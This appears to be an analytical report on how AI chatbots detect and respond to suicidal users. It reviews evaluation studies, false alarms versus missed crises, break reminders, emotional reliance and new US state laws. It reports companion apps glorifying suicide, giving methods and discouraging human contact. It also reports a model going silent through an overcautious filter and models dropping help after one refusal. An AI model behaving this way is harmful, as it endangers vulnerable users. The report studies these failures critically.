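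Newspapers reported a figure of 35.3%. Nix (2026) reported in TIME that chatbots frequently fail to refer people to resources (*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* went further and claimed that the models "did not offer useful resources" in 35% of the test dialogues.

Rein and colleagues took the conversations in which a model had met every criterion for recognising the crisis, and found that in 35.3% of them it missed at least one of the resource steps that the clinicians had specified. A reply that gave the number of a crisis line but did not suggest calling a friend could count as a failure. Of 200 failures the researchers examined, only 5.5% offered no route to human help at any point, although 18% offered none in the final reply. If the sample is typical, the models offered no route to human help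 in about 2% of the conversations where they had recognised the crisis.

Some of the remaining failures may be disagreements rather than errors. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models one of their own failing replies beside a reply that met the missed criterion, and asked separately which was the better message to send and which met the criterion. For 85% of the weight the models had lost, they could correctly identify the reply that met the criterion but didn't choose it as the better message. When the missing item was a resource, 39.4% of the models' written explanations openly defended leaving it out. The models may have been wrong, but the researchers acknowledge that the test's design can't settle whether the clinicians or the models had the better threshold.

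The companion apps did much worse, and their failures are hard to describe as differences of opinion. Liao and colleagues looked for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as glorifying suicide, giving methods and discouraging contact with other people. Between 77% and 93% of conversations with Replika and three Character.AI characters contained at least five instances of these, compared with 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17% for GPT-5.5. The Character.AI characters were also less likely to fully recognise a crisis once the user had an explicit plan.

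Chatbots that recognised a crisis didn't always reply safely. xAI's Grok 4.3 recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of them had five or more harmful instances. One judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored all 960 conversations, and the six experts reviewed only the definitions. Small differences between the better chatbots therefore mean little, but bias in the judge probably can't explain the wide gap between those chatbots and the companion apps.

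In Nepal and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.7 Flash still recommended outside help after an average of 9.94 of the 10 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01 because it almost always stopped after the first. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

However, a chatbot can be persistent without showing care. After the refusals began, Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 2% of them. Across all the chatbots, only 2% of replies urging the user to get help asked what was stopping them. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be, but they find it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal. That seems right for somebody who intends to die today, but less obviously right for somebody who has already been given a crisis line number many times.

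These results look inconsistent with Common Sense Media's report that Claude held firm when its testers pushed back. The two evaluations may have counted different things, since a chatbot can hold firm by asking about safety without repeating a referral. Claude Opus 5.5 also returned to the referral in 76% of conversations after the user changed the subject. Nepal and colleagues reached the models through a programming interface, without the instructions and safety features of the consumer apps, so Claude's helpline banner could not have appeared. Most evaluators test only the interface, so Transluce obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how it differs from the apps.

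### Is it better to flag too many people?

On NVIDIA's messages, Verily's filter raised eight false alarms for every crisis it missed. Nelson and colleagues consider a missed crisis worse than a false alarm, so they call the extra alarms "a trade-off that may be acceptable in high-risk healthcare contexts".

Bentley and colleagues tested whether AI judges that grade chatbots also tend to over-flag. They compared an AI judge's ratings with those of individual clinicians, one of whom was always a psychologist. The most common disagreement was a rating of high potential for harm from the judge and best practice from the clinician, which the researchers describe as the judge being more conservative. Over all 1,350 comparisons, however, the judge wrongly gave the worst rating 53 times and wrongly withheld it 61 times, so it did not show a general tendency to over-flag. The judge's mistakes in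 this study also affect only a chatbot's score, unlike a filter's, which affect a person.

The clinicians whose judgments set the standard also disagreed with one another. In Bentley and colleagues' study, they disagreed in about a quarter of cases, most often because one saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm. Rein and colleagues asked three clinicians to rate the safety of every reply in a conversation, not just the last, but abandoned the measure because the clinicians agreed barely more often than chance. If experts can't agree on which reply went wrong, a chatbot company can't easily identify the message at which it should have intervened.

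The argument for over-flagging is strongest when a flag only leads to a second look. If 2% of 100,000 messages were crises and the filter had the same error rates as on NVIDIA's messages, it would flag about 1,960 real crises and 13,800 false alarms, and miss about 40 crises. Reviewing each flag for one minute would take more than 260 hours. A health service might accept that workload in order to miss so few people. But false alarms can still cause missed crises, because a tired reviewer who has just dismissed seven harmless messages may also dismiss an eighth that is a real crisis. Nelson and colleagues worry about this kind of alert fatigue, and they conclude that the filter produces too many false alarms to be used without human oversight.

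The argument is weaker if a flag ends the conversation. Rein and colleagues found that one model in their test returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations. It was silent in 34.2% of those in which the user was growing more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The researchers attribute the silences to a safety filter that responds to the wrong signal. No reply is arguably worse than an imperfect one. This kind of caution produces both false alarms and missed crises, rather than accepting more of the first to reduce the second.

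When a flag alerts someone else, the person flagged may also lose control over who knows about it. The claim that a missed crisis is always worse than a false alarm holds only if false alarms do almost no harm, so it should carry less weight the harder the response is to undo.

### Five messages that are hard to classify

A better test would include messages that resemble a crisis but often aren't one. Each of the invented examples below shows something that the existing tests would score badly or not at all.

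"If this printer jams again I'm going to unalive myself" is almost certainly a joke. Nelson and colleagues sensibly put slang such as "unalive" into some of their crisis messages, because people also use it when they are serious. But their categories of ordinary messages don't obviously include jokes that use the same slang, so a filter could treat the word itself as a sign of danger and still score almost perfectly. Facebook's engineers had the same problem, and posts that reviewers had dismissed helped them with it. Showing a helpline number under the printer joke would be merely silly, but someone who jokes like this every day might learn to ignore the number before they need it.

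Suppose a man asks a chatbot to improve a farewell letter written by a character in his novel. The correct label depends on whether the man himself is at risk, so a clinician who sees only the message has to guess. A chatbot can do better by helping with the scene and asking once how he is. VERA-MH's rules can count an unnecessary question about safety as slightly suboptimal. That seems too strict here, because one gentle question barely inconveniences a novelist and gives a man who is writing about himself a chance to say so.

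Grief is harder to assess. A widow who writes, "I don't know how to be here without him," may be considering suicide or describing everyday grief. DistressBench has 21 conversations about grief and loss, 21 about loneliness and 40 about the fear of death, which it calls thanatophobia. Clinicians could delete any criterion that didn't fit a conversation, but 714 of the 718 checklists still require resources of some kind. That may be right for these conversations, since the clinicians wrote them to portray people in crisis, but it would be a poor rule for grief in general. A chatbot that learned from these checklists could come to treat a widow's sadness as a reason to refer her to a crisis line when she wanted to talk about her husband.

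A doctoral student asks which methods of suicide are most common among farmers, and why. Somebody planning a suicide could type the same words. The chatbot can discuss the statistics and refuse to give instructions whoever is asking, so it doesn't need to tell the two apart. A banner beside the answer would do the student no harm, and a refusal would waste her afternoon. The worst outcome would be a mistaken safety note that carried over into her later conversations.

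Finally, some people wish for years that they would not wake up but never intend to act. One of Nepal and colleagues' opening lines is "I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up", and every chatbot responded to lines like it with a referral. The first referral is reasonable because the chatbot has no information about how long the user has had the wish. But in 40% of the conversations that began this way, the chatbot raised outside help again after the user asked to change the subject. The share was 68% after a statement of intent to die, so the chatbots' responses did vary with severity, though less than one might hope.

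All ten refusals by the invented user in that study amount to not wanting to talk to anyone else, or believing that it wouldn't help. None of them is "I already see a therapist" or "I have a safety plan", so the study can't distinguish a chatbot that gives up too easily from one that would stop for a good reason. Adding a few refusals like these would be simple and would make persistence much easier to interpret.

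Experts are least certain about mild cases. When Liao and colleagues asked six experts to approve their definitions of five levels of risk, two rejected the definition of "early signs", the level between no risk and suicidal thoughts. At least five approved each of the others. Threshold creep is most likely at this lower boundary, where a reference standard would also be least useful for detecting it.

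### What happens to people who see a crisis message

No real users took part in any of the five tests, so the tests can't show whether a crisis message helps the person who receives it. Reports from users are few and come from very different sources. Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line said that people have already contacted the service after learning about it through chatbots, according to UA.News. These referrals may have saved some of their lives. But she said it remains unclear how well such referrals work and how a chatbot should hand a person over to a human.

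People who felt put off mostly say so in user forums, as ChatGPT's subscribers did about the router, while those who act on a referral are heard from when they contact a crisis line. These two sources can't show how common either response is, and both miss people who read the number, close the window and don't tell anyone.

Many people who need help may not respond to a helpline notice. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people called a crisis line after seeing its number during an online search about suicide. They also cite evidence that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. Someone who dismisses a notice may therefore be well or in more danger than average. A company that counted every dismissal as a false alarm would overestimate its error rate, and might then raise the threshold for showing the notice, so that fewer of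 the people who most need it would see it.

The largest gap is that none of the five research teams followed up with people flagged in error to find out whether they laughed it off, stopped confiding in the chatbot, or became slower to ask for help later. The harm could be close to zero for most of them. It could also fall mainly on people who already feel that others overreact to them, such as those with long-standing passive suicidal thoughts. Specificity can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures how often false alarms occur, not their effects.

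A chatbot company could test whether false alarms discourage people from talking about their feelings. The German trial of automated feedback after a depression questionnaire showed that researchers can assign such messages at random and compare people months later. Withholding a helpline from people who are clearly in danger would be wrong, but a company could run a trial on messages that score near its threshold, where nearly all the flags are probably false. Some weeks later, it could ask both groups whether they still talked about their feelings with the chatbot or with anyone else. People who had left the service after a needless alarm would be the hardest to reach, and a trial that lost touch with them would underestimate the harm of false alarms.

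## Break reminders and the idea of unhealthy use

Most people who spend hours with a chatbot are not in crisis, but companies have begun to prompt them too. In August 2025 OpenAI added a pop-up to long ChatGPT sessions that reads "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Users can click "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) doesn't give the number of minutes or messages that triggers the pop-up, and the company promised to "keep tuning when and how" the reminders appear. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) noted that streaming services and social networks already had similar reminders.

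A break reminder is about the mildest response any of these systems produces. Someone who sees the pop-up needlessly can dismiss it with one click. The harder problem for a company is knowing whether someone's use is unhealthy.

### What the nudges measure

Screen-time prompts on social media depend on minutes of use, usually compared with a daily limit. ChatGPT's break reminder depends on session length. Some laws now require notices at set intervals that a chatbot is not human, and these are not based on any measure of the user's state of mind. OpenAI also trains its models to respond to signs of emotional attachment, which the models have to infer from what people write.

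Elapsed time is a weak sign of harm. A student who revises with ChatGPT for three hours before an exam would probably see the reminder, while a man who spends 15 minutes every night asking whether his neighbours are watching him probably wouldn't. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that the danger often builds over days or weeks, through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. A timer that restarts with each session can't detect that gradual change.

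OpenAI treats time spent in ChatGPT as a poor measure of its usefulness. It prefers to look at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. But a person who has become dependent on ChatGPT also comes back every day, so this measure can't distinguish usefulness from dependence.

One advantage of a timer is that it works without any person or system reading the conversation. Chatbots' safeguards also become less reliable as a conversation goes on, a risk that has little to do with the user's habits. Morrin and colleagues note that Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing chatbot sessions in 2023 for a similar reason. If this is the concern, a prompt to start a new conversation might work better than a prompt to rest.

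### Emotional reliance

OpenAI's taxonomy of emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from "concerning patterns of use", such as when someone shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages indicate "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". That share of users would be about 1.5 million people.

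The two descriptions don't match. The taxonomy's example includes harm to the rest of a person's life, while the estimate mentions only attachment. A man who calls ChatGPT his best friend and still plays football with his other friends every week might fit the estimate's description but not the taxonomy's. OpenAI may have applied the stricter definition throughout and summarised it loosely, but readers can't tell which group the 0.15% represents.

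The harm is also hard to see in a conversation. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, a user writes that they like talking to AIs "more than real people". ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace those people, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The reply is kind and sensible, but the user's sentence doesn't show that they have dropped a friend or missed a day's work. They may only have had a bad day with their family.

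According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable replies on its new test of emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 97.6% between the August and October versions of the model. OpenAI built the test around cases that its earlier models had handled badly, so the 50.7% figure doesn't describe ordinary use. The test checks whether replies break the company's policy on unhealthy dependence, so a model that treated every fond remark as a sign of dependence could do well on it.

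OpenAI has made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing for new models, so how it distinguishes healthy from unhealthy use matters. The company says the taxonomy builds on its earlier work, including a large trial with the MIT Media Lab.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

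People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month. They also socialised less and had more problematic use. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for people's earlier scores.

This doesn't show that the extra minutes caused the harm, because the researchers didn't assign them. Someone who lost a job or a partner during the month might have become lonelier and so talked to ChatGPT more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

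The link with time was also fairly weak. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports a correlation of −0.217 between total time and the change in socialising. Squaring that figure shows time accounted for only about 5% of the variation between people. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. A reminder that appears only in long sessions might never have reached most participants, including many whose scores got worse.

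At typical levels of use, people assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those given a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavier users, non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence. Software that detects affection and emotional talk could therefore miss somebody who can no longer make a decision without asking ChatGPT.

These comparisons are less reliable than the random assignment of topics suggests. The researchers adjusted the results for the time people spent, which the assigned version and topic had affected. For example, people with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Adjusting for something the experiment has changed can bring back some of the bias that randomisation removes.

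OpenAI can't use the trial to determine where healthy use ends, either. Scores rose gradually with time, which doesn't indicate a cut-off. Most participants also scored well below any plausible cut-off. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Phang and colleagues also tried to detect unhealthy use by having a language model label more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence and "problematic use". Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most people triggered most labels rarely or never, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. If the labels are roughly right, the concern applies to a small group, so a reminder shown to everybody after a fixed time is poorly targeted.

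The researchers checked the labels against only a small set of internal examples, though the results did correlate with users' survey answers. They present the labels as a description of broad patterns, not a precise judgment of any one conversation. In the trial, a single message could trigger some labels for a whole conversation. Each extra message adds another chance of a false flag, so heavy users could look more attached simply because they write more. Phang and colleagues point out this bias and adjust for it in an appendix, but a company that used such labels to decide whom to interrupt would have to deal with it too.

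### How heavy gaming became a disorder

The World Health Organization (WHO) faced a similar problem with video games. The latest edition of its International Classification of Diseases, the ICD-11, includes gaming disorder. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three features: impaired control over gaming, gaming taking precedence over other interests and daily activities, and continuing to play, or playing more, despite bad consequences. The pattern must also cause significant impairment in an important area of life, such as family, school or work, and would normally have lasted at least 12 months, but the number of hours played is not a criterion.

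In 2016, 26 scholars wrote to WHO to oppose its proposed diagnosis of gaming disorder. In *Scholars’ open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder proposal*, Aarseth, Bean and colleagues (2017) accept that some gamers have serious problems, but object that researchers borrowed their criteria from drug addiction and gambling. Thinking about games a lot, playing to improve one's mood and lying to parents about how long one plays are common among people whose lives are going well. Criteria like these would therefore classify heavy gaming as an illness and produce "abundant false-positive cases", especially among children.

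They also worried about what happens to those children. In some countries, parents had already sent children to military-style camps for "gaming addiction", and reports of physical and psychological abuse followed. They thought that if WHO could create a disorder for gaming, it could also create one for sport, dancing or gardening.

Billieux, King and colleagues replied in *Functional impairment matters in the screening and diagnosis of gaming disorder* that impairment separates a disorder from a hobby. A teenager who plays for five hours a day but passes his exams and sees his friends doesn't qualify for the diagnosis. The review *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* adds that the WHO left out some of the criteria that heavy but healthy players often meet, such as tolerance, the need to play more for the same effect.

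This answers much of the complaint about false positives. It is a weaker answer to another of the scholars' objections, that heavy gaming may be a way of coping with a different problem. A depressed teenager who plays all night and fails at school is impaired, but treating the gaming might leave the depression untreated.

Screening for impairment can also identify people whom a symptom checklist would miss. In *Who seeks treatment for gaming?*, patients seeking help reported fairly few symptoms and little distress but substantial trouble in everyday life. The researchers suggest that gaming may relieve distress while crowding out other activities. If some people use chatbots in the same way, software that looks for distress would miss them because the chatbot keeps them calm.

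OpenAI's category resembles WHO's in some respects but rests on much less evidence about each person:

| | Gaming disorder | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Main sign | Impaired control, priority over other activities, continuing despite harm | Signs such as exclusive attachment to the model |
| Cost to the person | Significant impairment | Relationships, wellbeing or obligations suffer, in the taxonomy's example |
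| How long it lasts | Normally at least 12 months | No minimum stated; the estimate covers one week |
| Basis for the judgment | A diagnosis, which can draw on the person's life outside gaming | What the person writes to ChatGPT |

A gentle reply needs less justification than a diagnosis, so OpenAI doesn't have to wait 12 months before ChatGPT suggests calling a friend. But the 0.15% can't be the share of users with anything like gaming disorder, because a week of intense conversations after a divorce might be enough to put someone in that group.

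### "AI addiction" and "AI psychosis"

Neither of these newer labels is an established diagnosis. According to the 2026 review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, the ICD-11 recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder, and the current DSM recognises gambling disorder but lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study.

Researchers have started to measure and treat "AI addiction". *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* divides students into risk groups and proposes exercise as a remedy, but acknowledges that the label is not in the DSM-5. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, found at least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on criteria for substance use. They argue that there is no solid evidence of the impaired control, distress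 and impairment that an addiction requires, and warn of needless treatment.

Billieux also led the defence of gaming disorder, so he isn't opposed to new behavioural diagnoses in general. He applied the same test to gaming and chatbot use and reached opposite conclusions, which makes his doubts about a chatbot diagnosis more persuasive.

Later research hasn't removed those doubts. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Some researchers treated "dependence" and "addiction" as the same thing, while others insisted they were different. One study of "problematic use" was about plagiarism and cheating. Most of the studies were surveys taken at a single point in time, and more than half involved university students. They consistently linked compulsive use with depression and loneliness, but a single survey can't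 show which came first.

Some people do suffer, though. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a University of British Columbia study, examined 334 Reddit posts by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots or feared that they were. Some said they couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, and did worse at work or in their studies. The posts can't show how common these problems are or how long they last, but the problems go well beyond heavy use. A recognised diagnosis might help such people get treatment, as WHO argued for gaming. But a questionnaire with loose criteria could also classify many people as addicted who simply use ChatGPT every day at work.

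"AI psychosis" is a different kind of label because it adds a claim about cause to a long-established medical condition, for which people can already get treatment. Morrin and colleagues attribute the term to the media, which use it for people who drift into delusions over long exchanges with a chatbot. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes the evidence for the causal claim as limited, with the most direct support from case reports and conceptual papers. In any one case, the chatbot may have contributed to the delusions, or someone already becoming ill may have started talking to it day and night.

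To find out more, Morrin and colleagues suggest that clinicians report suspected cases, consenting patients donate their transcripts, and researchers link the transcripts to health records. They also warn that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, since two people can write much the same thing in very different states. This is a serious problem for software that tries to detect unhealthy attachment from messages alone.

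### Do reminders help?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any results on whether its break reminder shortens sessions or improves wellbeing, and the MIT trial didn't test reminders. Even if screen-time prompts worked well on social media, that evidence would be only a rough guide, because a social feed has no natural end, while many chatbot conversations finish when the user has an answer.

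Clicks on the pop-up wouldn't settle the matter either, because neither button means "I'll take a break". Morrin and colleagues propose more useful measures for chatbot research in general, such as how strongly people want to continue and how they sleep that night. OpenAI could randomly assign the reminder and compare users on these measures, but it would need volunteers. Phang and colleagues believe users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing.

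Fang and colleagues suggest a stronger nudge than a pop-up, in which the chatbot becomes more emotionally distant and encourages people to see others as they spend more time with it. But in their own study, among people with longer daily use, those assigned the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than those assigned text. The researchers didn't randomise the time spent, so this doesn't prove that a distant chatbot harms heavy users, but it is a reason to test the idea before a company adopts it.

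Reminders that a chatbot is not human may also backfire, according to Linnea Laestadius, a public-health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University. They argued this in a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Michigan State University (2026) reported.

People in relationships with chatbots already know that they are talking to software, and form strong attachments anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them. Confiding in someone, human or not, tends to make people feel closer to them. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains that a reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment it was meant to weaken. A reminder could also be painful for someone who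 turned to the chatbot out of loneliness. Campos-Castillo points out that a young person who died by suicide had written in a final message of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality.

The argument that reminders may do nothing is stronger than the argument that they do harm. Several studies support it, and telling people what they already know is unlikely to change much. The argument for harm is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly, and one death can't show that a reminder would have made things worse. The assumption that people already know what the reminder says also applies less well to someone who has come to believe that the chatbot is conscious, because the reminder would contradict that belief.

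According to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on how to word and deliver reminders, not an end to them. They expect less harm in less emotionally intense conversations. A notice at fixed intervals appears however intense the conversation is. A chatbot that withheld the notice from lonely users would first have to identify them, with the same kind of error-prone software that Phang and colleagues used.

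## Who sets the trigger criteria and who checks them

Some of these fixed-interval notices exist because of California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026 and also made suicide protocols compulsory for companion chatbots. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, calls the law the first comprehensive attempt by a state to regulate such chatbots for minors. Lawmakers left companies to decide when a chatbot must treat someone as suicidal and how often it may be wrong.

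### What SB 243 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that companies use "only" for purposes such as customer service or research, as well as most video-game characters and simple voice assistants. The word "only" probably means the law covers ChatGPT, since many people use it for office work but others confide in it. Gluck thinks the definition may also cover general tools such as tutors.

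The suicide protocol applies to users of all ages. A company can't offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers the user to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", and the company must publish details of the protocol online.

The only trigger criterion is the word "expresses," which doesn't distinguish between a suicide plan for tonight, a passive wish to die that someone has had for years, and a joke. One company could show a helpline number at every mention of suicide and another only after a clear statement of intent, and both could argue that they comply. Companies don't have to include a cut-off in the details they publish.

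A company must also tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to an AI. It must remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours in a continuing conversation.

The most promising sentence in the law is "An operator shall use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." But the law doesn't define "evidence-based" or make clear what the company has to measure. Researchers have extensively tested questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, but those rely on direct questions. A classifier that infers suicidal thoughts from a conversation about something else is a different method and needs its own evidence. The sentence also appears in the section on annual reports, which don't have to include any measurement of suicidal thoughts.

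From July 2027, companies must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, along with their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing harmful replies. The office must then post data from the reports online. Under the law, a report "shall include only the information listed", so a company that wanted to disclose its error rates would have to publish them elsewhere.

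Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. A user might have a case if they never received the required notice, but probably not if they received repeated needless ones, because the law doesn't prohibit those.

### What a count of referrals can show

Suppose two companies each handle 50,000 messages a year from people who are truly suicidal, and each reports 100,000 notices to the state:

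| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Notices reported | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Notices to people in crisis | 45,000 | 10,000 |
| Needless notices | 55,000 | 90,000 |
| Crisis messages missed | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 45% | 10% |

California would publish the same figure for both companies, although B misses eight times as many crises.

A count can still reveal a gross failure. If a service with ChatGPT's 1.5 million or more apparently suicidal users a week reported only 10,000 notices in a year, its protocol would be missing most of those users. A sudden jump from one year to the next would also be a reason to ask whether the company had changed its threshold, though user growth or negative news coverage could also cause one.

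The law doesn't define what counts as one notice, and the definition could change the figures by a factor of ten. All the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested would probably meet California's minimum. But if each repeated referral counted as a notice, Gemini 3.7 Flash would have issued about 1,640 across its 150 conversations before the user changed the subject, while Claude Opus 5.5, which rarely repeated a referral, would have issued about 150. The count also wouldn't show that the chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support.

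An earlier version of SB 243 would have required more useful numbers. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, companies would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. Comparing detections with notices would have shown whether the software was detecting crises without responding to them. According to a California Assembly analysis, that version also required regular independent audits, with a public summary of the findings. The final law includes none of this. The reported numbers would have covered only the crises the software detected, so the audits would have been the better chance to learn about the ones it missed.

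### New York and the laws of 2026

New York's law took effect in November 2025, two months before California's, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Its definition, as given in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), is narrower and covers only systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems designed and marketed primarily for research, technical help or efficiency, which makes it easier for the maker of a general chatbot to argue that the law doesn't apply.

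New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm but does not require reports. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California and New York passed companion chatbot laws in 2025, and other states soon followed. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by June 2026, though it names only eleven. All of these laws require a crisis protocol. Gluck compares two of the new laws with California's in detail. The table also includes New York's law and a second California law, known as Adam's Law.

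| Law | What triggers a response | How the company must detect it | What it must publish or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm | "Reasonable efforts" | Nothing |
| California SB 243, 2025 | User "expresses" suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | "Evidence-based methods", undefined | Protocol and number of notices |
| Washington, 2026 | As in New York, plus eating disorders | "Reasonable methods" | Protocol and number of notices |
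| Oregon, 2026 | Suicidal or self-harm thoughts, or intent | "Evidence-based methods", undefined | Protocol and number of referrals |
| Adam's Law, California, 2026 | For parent alerts or a direct helpline link: "credible and imminent threat" | The company "determines" it | Child safety policy and audit summary |

None of the five sets a numerical threshold or requires a company to report how often its software is wrong. Each describes a kind of person or message and leaves the company to decide how certain the software must be.

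Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, comes closest to addressing the refusals that Nepal and colleagues studied. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, the company must use "clinical best practices" to choose an additional intervention. The law doesn't specify the intervention, so a gentle question about safety and a call to the police might both qualify.

The list of triggers has also grown as more states have acted. Washington and Georgia added eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island added harm to others or imminent violence. These additions are much easier to trace than changes in a company's software because each has a date and a public text. There are good reasons for them, but Gluck asks how companies will distinguish harmful talk about eating from ordinary questions about health. For example, a teenager who asks how many calories a runner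 needs could have an eating disorder or be training for a race.

### Adam's Law

California's second law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods that he used. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

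The final text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a company to act only if it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* described a much looser trigger, reporting that companies must notify parents if young users "show signs of emotional distress". OpenAI uses almost the same words as the law for reports to the police about violence, and it was still able to loosen how it applied them after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

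Even then, the company can either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. If it alerts a parent, it must tell the child, and it can't send the alert if doing so risks serious harm to the child. That exception could protect a pupil like the one in Durham whom a Gaggle alert outed to an unsupportive family, provided the company knows enough about the family to see the danger. If it doesn't, it can safely choose the crisis line.

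Once a company notifies a parent of such a threat, it must keep for at least three years any conversation that indicates a risk of self-harm, and it can't delete the child's account during that time. These records could be essential evidence after a death. But a 14-year-old whose short story led to a mistaken alert might have that story stored as evidence of self-harm until she is 17. Adam's Law has no procedure of its own for marking the record as a mistake.

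The law also replaces SB 243's reminders for minors, which suggested a break after three hours. Unless a parent changes the settings, a chatbot will have to stop a child's session after one hour and limit the child to two hours a day. Nothing in the law explains how lawmakers chose these numbers. The new rules begin in July 2027, but the old reminders probably end in January 2027 because the law sets no later date for deleting them, so California seems to have left a six-month gap with neither.

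In October 2026 New York also passed a second law, which bans a list of "unsafe" chatbot features for children. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* reports that the list includes unprompted emotional questions and the use of a child's private health information from earlier conversations. Depending on the definitions, the ban could cover a chatbot asking a teenager who sounds low how they are, or using a suicidal message from two days before. California's law avoids the second problem because its limits on memory exempt information needed for a child's safety. Gluck told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

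### Experts whom the companies choose

Since the laws leave the threshold to companies, the experts who advise those companies could have more influence over it than lawmakers do. OpenAI has two main groups of advisers. The Global Physician Network consists of doctors and psychologists who write ideal replies, grade ChatGPT's answers and comment on the company's definitions. The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which OpenAI announced in October 2025, began with eight researchers and clinicians who advise on what healthy use of AI should look like.

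OpenAI chose the members of both groups and decides what to ask them. When it announced the council, it said it remained responsible for its own decisions, so the council is advisory and can't veto a threshold. OpenAI's statement that it consulted 260 physicians doesn't show that any of them approved the setting now in use.

Neither group appears to have published its own report, a record of disagreements or a recommended threshold. Outsiders learn about the advice from OpenAI's announcements, which have included some useful details, such as how often clinicians agreed about ChatGPT's replies. Medical panels have well-documented conflicts of interest, but they publish the definitions they adopt, and most of those in the study by Moynihan and colleagues disclosed their members' financial ties, so other doctors could challenge them.

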